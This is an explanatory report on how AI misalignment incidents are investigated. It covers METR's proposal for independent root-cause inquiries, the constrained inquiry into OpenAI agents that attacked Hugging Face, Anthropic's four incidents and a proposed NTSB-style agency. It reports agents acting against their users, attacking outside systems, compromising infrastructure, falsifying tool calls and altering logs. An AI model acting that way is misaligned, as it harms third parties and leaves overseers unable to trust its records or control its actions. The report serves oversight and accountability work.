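Suppose that after the warehouse accident, investigators put the probability that the simulator taught the robot its dangerous habit at 30%. Whether anyone should act on this depends on the cost of being wrong. Let C be the cost of acting on a false suspicion and L the loss from ignoring a true one. Acting is worthwhile if:

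p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If the engineers' suspicion is false, changing the simulator and retraining might waste $10,000, while leaving a real fault might cost $40,000 in later repairs. They should act if the suspicion is more than 20% likely to be true. They can also test the new policy and change the simulator back if the change made no difference.

The operator has to decide whether to stop the fleet before investigators find the cause, because someone else could be injured in the meantime. If a needless stop costs $50,000 and further injuries would cost $2 million, the operator should stop the robots when the probability of further injuries is above about 2.4%.

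A civil court would need to find the claim against the simulator's supplier more than 50% likely to be true before holding it liable, because the court treats a wrong verdict for either side as equally bad. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Engineers can repair a fault without knowing who introduced it, but someone claiming damages has to connect a particular party's conduct to the injury.

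The public may also need some findings before the investigation is complete. Anthropic says it relied on a preliminary analysis in July so it could disclose the incidents quickly. That was reasonable as a way to warn others, although the analysis's conclusion about the cause was later replaced. Investigators can publish early if they keep their account of what happened, which they can often confirm from the records, separate from their explanation of why.

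### METR's proposal for independent investigations

On 28 July 2026, two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

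The proposal asks what happened and why. Investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training:

- Did specific reinforcement-learning runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
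- Would the developer's planned changes reliably address the cause?

To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data with classifiers. For more thorough investigations, it suggests ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower early ones to provide basic facts sooner.

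### The dispute over the Hugging Face inquiry

The terms of the inquiry that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI fell well short of this:

| | METR's proposal | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days over three visits |
| Models | Access to every model involved | No access to the research model behind most of the attack |
| Training | Searches of training data and, if possible, ablation tests | Out of scope |
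| Records | Complete transcripts or working environments | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |

OpenAI originally planned for two days. Wijk and colleagues answered seven agreed questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. They did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation worked, or how agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

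OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but it could not stop the investigators from describing the terms in general. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The public report could include at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Outside readers therefore have less material for judging the agents' goals.

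Critics argued that a report on these terms was not independent, because OpenAI could edit it and decline to invite the same people again. They also objected to the narrow range of dates and questions. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI similarly wrote in The Guardian that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent", according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*.

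Wijk and colleagues reply that voluntary access is valuable and that investigators should avoid discouraging it. They acknowledge that knowing their work might make developers less willing to invite outsiders affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their conclusions and note that OpenAI was forthcoming.

Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they had pointed out gaps, and the report includes falsified tool calls that are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. But their admission also confirms part of the criticism, because investigators who depend on future invitations have a reason to be tactful. The limits on scope matter even more than the editing, because investigators who may not ask about training can report every finding honestly and still leave the cause unknown.

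Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. METR gets an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and it can talk to employees who may share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary, although both sides must agree to any extension.

By August, the arrangement had already led Anthropic to the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic found it while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, but found no further incidents of similar severity.

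### Compulsory powers

Arnold and Llerena argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack, and that legal requirements to report such incidents are insufficient. They propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, question employees and hire outside experts. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records.

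The proposed body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with groups such as METR. To protect developers' interests, Arnold and Llerena would allow investigations only after clearly defined triggers and would limit each one to the incident. The law could protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority to avoid duplicate investigations.

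With such a body, investigators would not need to stay on good terms with the developer. The body could also ask about training without the developer's permission. In the Hugging Face case, the body might have demanded access to the encrypted research model so that investigators could try counterfactual replay.

The comparison with aviation is limited because AI incidents, unlike most air crashes, may go unnoticed. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in July to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. An agency that waits for a report therefore depends on the developer's monitoring.

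A duty to preserve evidence would also have to cover the training records and the exact checkpoint, which later updates may overwrite. Even then, the agents may have altered the logs. Baggili and Behzadan expected criminals to plant false evidence in AI investigations, but in the Hugging Face case the agents planted it themselves. In October 2026, METR called on developers to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

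Congress had not created such a body by the autumn of 2026. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI with 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due by 1 October. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chances of federal AI safety legislation before the November election might be remote.
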